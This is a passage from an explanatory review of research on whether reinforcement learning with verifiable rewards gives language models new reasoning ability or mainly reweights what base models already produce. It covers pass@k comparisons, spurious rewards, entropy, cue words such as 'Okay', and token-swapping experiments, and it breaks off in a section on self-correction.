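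They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it at several points during the run:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
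| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. At 150 steps, coverage had fallen by only 0.8 points, or about seven of 821 problems.

The crossing is also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. On the new problems at k = 256, three scored 69.2% to 69.7%, level with or slightly above the base model. On MATH-500, all six scored above it, though by at most 1.2 points. These results are more consistent with RLVR adding little coverage than with it always removing some.

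Results on individual problems strengthen the case. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

### Are the trained model's solutions already likely under the base model?

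Yue and colleagues then examined the reasoning itself, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives a whole answer of $T$ tokens the probability $P$, its perplexity on that answer is

$$\text{PPL} = P^{-1/T}$$

A low perplexity means that the model finds the text easy to predict. The base model and the trained model each generated 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower part of its range on its own answers, so the trained model wrote the kind of text that the base model was already most likely to write.

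Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution. Low perplexity therefore rules out a wholesale change in how the model writes, but the model could still make a few decisive choices that the base model would rarely make.

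Distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on text written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above the base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage when it exists. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the teacher had itself been through reward training. Wu and colleagues compared reward training with fine-tuning on worked solutions more closely, using the same starting model and the same problems for both. On Minerva, reward training scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 (55% to 67%).

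### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 12% of the problems within 128 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that writes a thousand muddled solutions will sometimes reach the right number by chance. At large k, these lucky answers could raise the base model's pass@k score above the RL-trained model's, even if the base model can't solve the extra problems by reasoning.

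Yue and colleagues anticipated this. For the hardest problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%, they read every solution that reached the right answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess without working, the base model had valid solutions for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass the tests by guessing.

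In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their metric, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator, but c counts only the attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They had a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each chain of thought three times, and they reported results for chains that passed at least one check, most checks or all three.

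They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version. Ordinary pass@k reproduced Yue's pattern. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. In one AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the correct answer, 480.

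This is a serious objection to using AIME curves alone, but it doesn't overturn the whole result. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could reach correct solutions with enough attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The judge may also favour the trained model's writing style, because its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a terse but sound solution could fail. Wen's group read many of the disputed cases and agreed with the judge's rejections, which makes such a bias less likely to explain the whole gap.

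They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts reason soundly, that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 5% of the time. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is about +2.24 for a sound attempt and −0.25 for an unsound one, so training favours sound reasoning without checking it. Both sides can accept this argument, since it starts with a model that already reasons soundly in some attempts. Training also left some unsound reasoning in place. After 400 steps, on training questions that the model now answered correctly almost every time, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers to a typical question.

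In programming, where lucky guesses are not the issue, Wen and colleagues found gains with ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model with up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead, and its whole lead came from medium and hard problems. These findings contradict Yue's programming result, most likely because the training recipes differed. In mathematics, the Skywork recipe produced no clear gap between the trained model and its starting model at large k, even when the judge graded the reasoning.

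### Longer training on more kinds of task

The ProRL team offered another explanation for the crossings. According to Wen and colleagues, the team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single domain and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. The team trained its own model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, using GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model exploring. One was to reset the reference model periodically, as DeepSeek did. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

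Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the resulting models with thousands of attempts per problem. They compared results question by question, which let them count gains and losses separately. The 48 gains and 175 losses mentioned earlier are for the second ProRL model. Only nine of those gains were in mathematics, and the other 39 were in areas such as logic puzzles, science and programming.

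In three of the puzzle families, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts, which directly supports ProRL's claim. In others, the base model caught up or overtook it. On one hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of problems with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

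Some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing. If two identical models each have a one-in-k chance of solving a problem per attempt, there is a 23% chance that the first fails all k attempts and the second succeeds at least once. But chance would produce about as many losses as gains, and ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by more than three to one. So longer and broader training extended coverage on a few kinds of task, but the model lost more coverage elsewhere.

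The choice of starting model complicates this result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has already learned from a reward-trained teacher, so its coverage includes more than pretraining supplied. AceReason and Skywork-OR1 also started from distilled models. If such a model matches its reward-trained version at large k, the match shows that the latest round of reward training added little coverage, but not that all of the model's coverage came from pretraining.

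### Problems the starting model cannot solve

On familiar benchmarks a base model may solve nearly everything within 1,024 attempts, which leaves a trained model almost no room to improve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that a model had failed to solve. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems and kept only those with whole-number answers and clear wording. They then removed any that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model could solve within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To exclude wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if one of two much stronger OpenAI models reached the listed answer.

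They then drew 1,024 attempts per problem from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The final benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model missed, including 41 that every base model missed. The problems aren't especially difficult for people. Their median rating is 4 out of 10, and the hardest of the 41 is rated 6.5.

For each trained model, the test counts how many of the problems its starting model missed it can solve within 1,024 attempts:

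| Trained model | Training | Missed by starting model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | reward | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5B | reward | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | reward | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | reward | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The extra training between the two ProRL versions raised the number of problems solved by two. The distilled models did far better, which suggests that small models can learn to solve such problems from examples, but that reward training mostly fails to teach them how. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the setups differ too much for a direct comparison of methods.

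The benchmark contains only problems that the starting model missed, so it can measure gains but not losses. It may also overstate the gains. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time, and would then probably solve the problem on a second run without any training. Sampling the starting model again would show how many of the six to 21 successes are problems it could already solve.

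Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed the failed group in *QuestA*. They first trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on easy and hard problems. Training on the easy problems, which the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, lowered pass@k at large k. Training on the hard ones, which it solved at most once in eight attempts, raised pass@k but took much longer. The choice of training problems can therefore determine whether the curves cross, and Yue's models had trained mostly on school arithmetic and standard competition problems.

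To speed up learning on hard problems, Li and colleagues put part of a written solution into the question. For one problem about an unknown function, the hint reveals that applying the function twice returns the original number. The hints were the first half of each solution at the start of training and only the first quarter later. If a problem needs two steps and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000. With the first step supplied, it succeeds once in 100, which is often enough for reward training to work.

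Without hints at test time, single-attempt accuracy rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. The number of problems unsolved after 32 attempts fell from five to two and from six to three, respectively, and the trained model still solved every problem that its starting model had solved. But with only 32 attempts, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would miss it in about a fifth of such tests. The hints also came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the model had outside help in finding solutions, even though it was never trained to write the hints itself.

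*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest shift. The researchers worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of what each model could solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that edge. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the curriculum-trained model solved 226.

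The size of this effect is open to doubt. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and 23% with 256, whereas Li and colleagues list a single-attempt score of 76% for a model of that name. Another of the five starting models has a reported score of 17% on AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, yet Wen's group relied on it to judge mathematical reasoning. A short limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain such low scores, in which case training may have taught the models to cope with the test conditions. Some of the counts in Cai's paper also disagree with its percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper counts 86.

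Cai and colleagues compare the full curriculum only with the starting model and ordinary RLVR, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions alone. Like the hints in *QuestA*, those solutions changed which attempts the model could learn from. Both studies show that training that includes reward can extend coverage, but not that the model found the new solutions by itself.

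### Temperature and the loss of diversity

Large-k tests favour models whose attempts differ from one another. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a thousand attempts are no better than one. Researchers measure this variety with entropy, which for a single next-token choice is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

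Reward training usually lowers a model's entropy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, by Cui and colleagues (2025), analyses why. As *PEAR* (2025) summarises the result, entropy falls when training reinforces tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 60% of attempts and by another in 6%. About 61% of the time, a group of eight attempts will not include the rarer method. In those groups, training reinforces only the common method, and because probabilities must add up to one, the rarer method tends to become less likely even though it works. Exact re-weighting would have kept the ratio between the two methods at ten to one.

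This loss can remove the kind of behaviour that the new-behaviour view predicts. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that self-checking, error correction and rare solutions tend to occur where entropy is high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a severe fall in entropy is associated with poor calibration, a mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A trained model could therefore learn something useful on some problems and still score below its base model because its answers to others have become too uniform.

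Raising the temperature restores some variety, so the comparison depends on the temperature used. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023). The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. Matching average entropy is only a rough correction, because a higher temperature spreads probability over all tokens, not specifically those that lead to the abandoned method. Wu and colleagues found trained models whose entropy per token had risen while their final answers had become less varied.

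Training can also preserve variety. Entropy rose during the *QuestA* run. The Skywork model, which did best of the reward-trained models on MATH-Beyond, was trained with a higher temperature and with adjustments to keep entropy up. It was also larger than the others, so its result doesn't show how much entropy helped.

### What a finite number of attempts can prove

The earlier calculation for a model that failed 8,192 times works for any number of attempts. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with k failures is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$, or roughly 3/k. The table adds what the re-weighting formula, with β at 0.2, would make of that rate:

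| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate | After re-weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 11 | 94% |
| 128 | 1 in 43 | 78% |
| 256 | 1 in 86 | 64% |
| 1,024 | 1 in 342 | 30% |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,735 | 5% |

Re-weighting alone could thus turn a problem that the base model missed 256 times into one that the trained model usually solves. Newly solved problems at k = 256 are good evidence that training made them practical to solve, but poor evidence that the base model lacked the solution. If the base model fails in thousands of attempts, a high success rate after training is harder to explain by re-weighting. Similarly, a solution that the trained model no longer produces in 128 attempts may only have become rarer.

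A grading program can also distort the count at any k. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found graders that rejected correct answers for listing numbers in a different order, and others that read only the first boxed answer. If a model boxed 20 and then corrected it to the right answer, 25, the second kind of grader would mark it wrong. This penalises self-correction, which reward training is supposed to encourage.

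Nearly all these measurements come from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *QuestA* used models of about 1.5 billion, the curriculum study stopped at 8 billion, and Wu's group stopped at 14 billion. In a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues extended their range to 72 billion and described a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier. They reported the same pattern there. But they limited their conclusion to RLVR in the open-source community and said its gains "rarely expand" what a model can solve, a softer claim than their paper's.

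## Style and single words: how few choices carry the gain

Pass@k counts the problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show what reward training changed in the model's writing. Researchers can test the style account more directly by changing how a base model writes without changing its weights, then measuring how much of the gain appears.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied alignment, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a few examples should be enough, so they collected only 1,000, with varied prompts and answers in one consistent style.

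In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared an aligned chat model with its untuned version token by token. They ran the untuned model over an answer the chat model had written and recorded, at each position, how high the chat model's token ranked among the untuned model's candidates. The two models' choices mostly matched, and the differences were concentrated in stylistic words.

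*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. To measure superficiality, some supporters count training examples, some count changed parameters, and others ask whether a prompt alone is enough. The studies of reasoning count changed tokens. A change that is small on one of these measures can be large on another.

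In an early study, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on long chains of thought. The structure of the demonstrations was critical, but the content of individual steps hardly mattered. Performance changed little when the model was trained on incorrect samples or on samples with the reasoning keywords removed. This fits the view that such training teaches form rather than facts, but it counts against the crudest style account, because the model could learn without the characteristic words. The structure of a long chain of thought also includes backtracking and checking, which many people would call reasoning rather than style.

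### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using the same algorithm, GRPO, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An attempt earns the reward if... | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the original model's most common one | 27.1 |
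| its answer matches a particular wrong one | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts some answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, Shao's group kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that gave that wrong answer. The coin toss is the most telling case because it produced nearly three-quarters of the usual gain without any information about which attempts were right.

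Shao and colleagues traced much of this to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output too. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Most of the rewards quickly made code more common. Random rewards did so more gradually, but eventually raised its share above 95%. Forcing the model before training to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so writing code more often can produce much of the gain without any training.

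Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how a coin-toss reward can favour one habit over another, even though on average it pushes each attempt up as often as down. Clipping stops an update once a probability has moved past a set margin. With a margin of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but a downward push on it stops at 0.72. Clipping therefore limits only the downward pushes on likely tokens, so whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common. When Shao's group removed clipping, the steady rise disappeared, and separate runs went up or down by chance.

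The effect depends heavily on the model, because amplifying a habit helps only if the model already has it and the habit is useful. Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, and forcing the Python opening on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Rewarding correct answers also improved the model's reasoning in ordinary language, which amplifying the code habit cannot explain. After 150 steps, the model rewarded by coin toss used code in 410 of 500 answers and scored 65%. The model rewarded for correct answers used code in only 237, fewer than before training, and scored 78%. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers kept a clear advantage.

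### Was the model remembering the answers?

The result on AIME 2025 points to another explanation, memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. MATH-500 was most likely in Qwen's pretraining data, in which case reinforcement learning could raise its score by making it recall answers more often.

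To rule out recall, researchers trained models on new, randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model learning to cope with the official chat format, which sharply lowers the base model's accuracy.

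*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that these rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. But contamination may not be the only cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. For all three, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. This suggests that the prompt can draw out useful behaviour even when there is no memorised answer to retrieve, and that random updates sometimes reinforce that behaviour.

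The clipping explanation is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

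In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their conclusion is about random rewards on Qwen models. It makes a rise in a Qwen model's MATH-500 score poor evidence of new reasoning, but it doesn't show that correct rewards teach nothing. The AIME 2025 scores and the arithmetic experiment both suggest that correct rewards do teach something.

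### A single opening word

The best evidence for the style account is in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026). They supplied the first two tokens of an answer and let the base model write the rest. To find good openings without an answer key, they took the 20 that the model was most likely to produce, had it answer repeatedly from each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

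For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the search found a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the reward-trained version's 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised it from 72% to 87%.

Reward training makes the same openings more likely, increasing the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues forced the cue throughout a training run, the training added little further gain.

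The cue does more than lengthen the answer. It increased the length of Olmo's answers from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced answers twice as long as the cued ones and scored below the uncued model. The effect of "Okay" also depends on where it appears. At the start of the first or second paragraph, it raised accuracy to between 69% and 71%, from 38% without it in the same test. At the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth, it lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

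The effect of "Okay" comes from the training data. Late in pretraining, Olmo was trained on many machine-written reasoning texts, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those texts and repeated the last part of the training. Opening with "Chicken" then raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as opening with "Okay" in the same model. In another edited version of the texts, "Okay" introduced questions instead of solutions. When its answer opened with "Okay", the model trained on this version wrote a new question, and its accuracy was 0.2%.

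So the opening word selects a way of working that the model has already learned from text. This supports the re-weighting view for these models, but it complicates the idea of a base model, because Olmo's pretraining included demonstrations of the behaviour that reward training is supposed to produce. If a reward-trained model wrote those demonstrations, reinforcement learning contributed indirectly to the base model's abilities. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and they warn that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can elicit.

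### The tokens where a solution can fork

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the important choices throughout the answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, they measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one option had nearly all the probability. A fifth had an entropy above 0.67. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of the next step, while those with the lowest entropy completed a word or a formula. They call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens.

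They then trained models with the usual reward but updated them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-32B, this raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 55.8% with ordinary training to 63.5%, and AIME 2025 accuracy from 45.6% to 56.7%. The gains were about 5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and about 1 point for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training only on the other four-fifths of tokens did much worse than ordinary training.

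After 1,360 steps of ordinary training on the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the forks, the most uncertain positions, were the same as in the base model. Reward training seems to work mainly on decisions where the base model was already uncertain, as re-weighting would predict. But the experiment shows which tokens are useful to learn from, not how much the model learned from them. All tokens share the same weights, so an update at one fork can change the text everywhere else. The evidence outside the Qwen family is also weak. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and needed fine-tuning on another model's solutions before reward training could start.

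### Swapping tokens between the two models

If the gain depends on a few token choices, the base model should improve when the trained model makes those choices for it. Meng, Huang and colleagues (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and two reward-trained versions of it. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. They also tested the reverse, with the base model making some of the trained model's choices.

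| AIME 2024 | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model borrows from SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL borrows from base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Base model borrows from DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO borrows from base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

The two training recipes are SimpleRL and DAPO. With 38 tokens taken from the SimpleRL version, the base model matched that version's performance. Replacing 29 of the SimpleRL version's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. Most of these replacements were sensible, and a reader might consider many of them interchangeable with the originals. Mixing the two models' tokens may itself hurt performance, though, because the SimpleRL version fell below the base model in the replacement test on AIME 2025.

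Where the trained and base models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Fine-tuning on given texts changed far more positions than reward training did.

Meng, Huang and colleagues conclude that reward training selects rather than invents. That is a fair description of single tokens, but a long series of ordinary choices can lead to a solution that sampling from the base model would almost never find. If the base model made each of 38 choices with a probability of one in three, it would make all of them about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A correct solution doesn't need every one, though, since the base model solves 8% of these problems with none. DAPO, the stronger of the two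 recipes, needed about seven times as many borrowed tokens, so better training seems to involve more decisions.

### How much comes from the opening, and how much from later choices?

Zhang and colleagues put these explanations to the test on a single pair of models, Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained from it with GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Their decoder, RL-Replace, combines the two models as follows:

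1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far, and each assigns probabilities to the next token.
2. The program compares the two models' most likely tokens.
3. If they differ, it writes the trained model's token. If they match, it samples a token from the base model at temperature 0.6.
4. It adds that token to the text both models read, and repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

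The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy reached 18.44%. Zhang and colleagues express this as the share of the gain recovered:

$$\frac{18.44 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} \approx 90.5\%$$

The 95% interval is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family. Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution, recovered 18% to 27%. On AIME, power sampling was no better than always choosing the base model's most likely token, and it nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition or never reached a result.

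Every RL-Replace answer began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues measured that word separately. They also tested rules that insert other words typical of the trained model:

| What the base model wrote with | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
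| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| "Wait" inserted by rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| "Re" (as in "Re-examining") inserted by rule | 4.3% | 10.8% |

"Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. The third row controls for the possibility that the base model only needed to stop sampling at random when it was unsure. Removing that randomness gained 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit came from which tokens the trained model chose.

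Wang, Dravid and colleagues found a larger role for the opening. They used different models, allowed almost 32,000 tokens per answer, and chose their cues by search. They also trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on the MATH training set, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps on a different set of problems. The comparison between SimpleRL and DAPO suggests that the first word may account for less of the gain after harder or longer training, but nobody has varied the training while holding everything else fixed. Adding "Alright" raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which is modest given that the base model's accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs.

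Borrowing a few tokens also avoided much of the usual loss of variety. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and RL-Replace 9.7. With 256 attempts, RL-Replace solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Alternating between whole answers from the two models, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%.

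RL-Replace's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. The method also runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts. Still, the result weakens one inference from the crossing pass@k curves. A trained model can have learned choices that would help its base model solve more problems, yet only match the base model at large k because its own answers lack variety. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these choices lead to solutions the base model could never write.

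### Why a small change need not be superficial

Four per cent amounts to about 250 tokens in a typical answer. An AIME answer is a number from 0 to 999, which takes only about ten yes-or-no choices to specify, so the trained model could easily supply parts of the solution through 250 choices, and it sometimes did. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about five of the borrowed tokens per answer were numbers. In one geometry problem, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, and the trained model wrote 6. Most of the other replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or reflective words such as "Wait".

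Each token taken from the trained model also changes the text that the base model continues from. RL-Replace answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504, although the base model generated 96% of the tokens in these answers. The number of replaced tokens therefore measures how often the trained model intervenes, but it is a poor measure of how much each replacement affects the rest of the answer.

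On one AIME 2025 problem, a one-word intervention by the trained model led to the correct answer. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. After these were added to get 118, the base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model wrote "Wait" instead. The two models then checked whether the groups overlapped, found that both contained (0, 0), and corrected the total to 117. The base model wrote most of that check, but it had never reached 117 in 16 attempts on its own.

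Adding "Wait" more often can make answers worse, which suggests that the word is not only a matter of style. The trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but when Zhang and colleagues forced it wherever the base model started a heading after a formula, accuracy fell by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong. The failure of "Okay" in later paragraphs fits the same pattern. Because a word can help at one point and do harm at another, it is useful only if the model can pick the right places for it, which depends on the mathematics already in the answer.

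Some of that judgement exists before reward training. A classifier that used only the base model's confidence and the position in the answer could pick out the places where training had changed the probabilities most. Given one such place and one ordinary one, it ranked them correctly 97% to 98% of the time. But resampling at the places it flagged did not improve accuracy, so the base model's uncertainty helps locate the decisions, while the improvement comes from what the trained model chooses there.

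No one has yet tested whether the timing of reflective words matters by itself. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping only the trained model's reflective replacements, in their original positions, and comparing them with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. Even a well-timed reflective word may not be enough to correct an error. In the AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, an RL-Replace answer placed the diagonals along the axes, and the trained model then wrote "Wait". The text that followed included a correct objection to that assumption, but the solution still relied on it and reached the wrong answer, 959.

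## Self-correction: learned from reward, or already present?

Self-correction means noticing an error in one's own reasoning and fixing it without outside help. Counting words like "Wait" doesn't measure this, because "Wait" can introduce either a real correction, as when the total of 118 became 117, or a discussion that leaves the mistake in place, as in the rhombus problem. Reward training could teach some of the steps in self-correction while only encouraging others.

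### Four steps

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, give a short example. The number n is 2 more than a multiple of 7, and the question is what remainder (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leaves on division by 7. The model reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly states that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. Correcting this takes four steps:

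1. Detecting that something is wrong.
2. Locating the error, which is in the division of 192.
3. Returning to an earlier point, here the product 4 × 6 × 8, and abandoning what followed.
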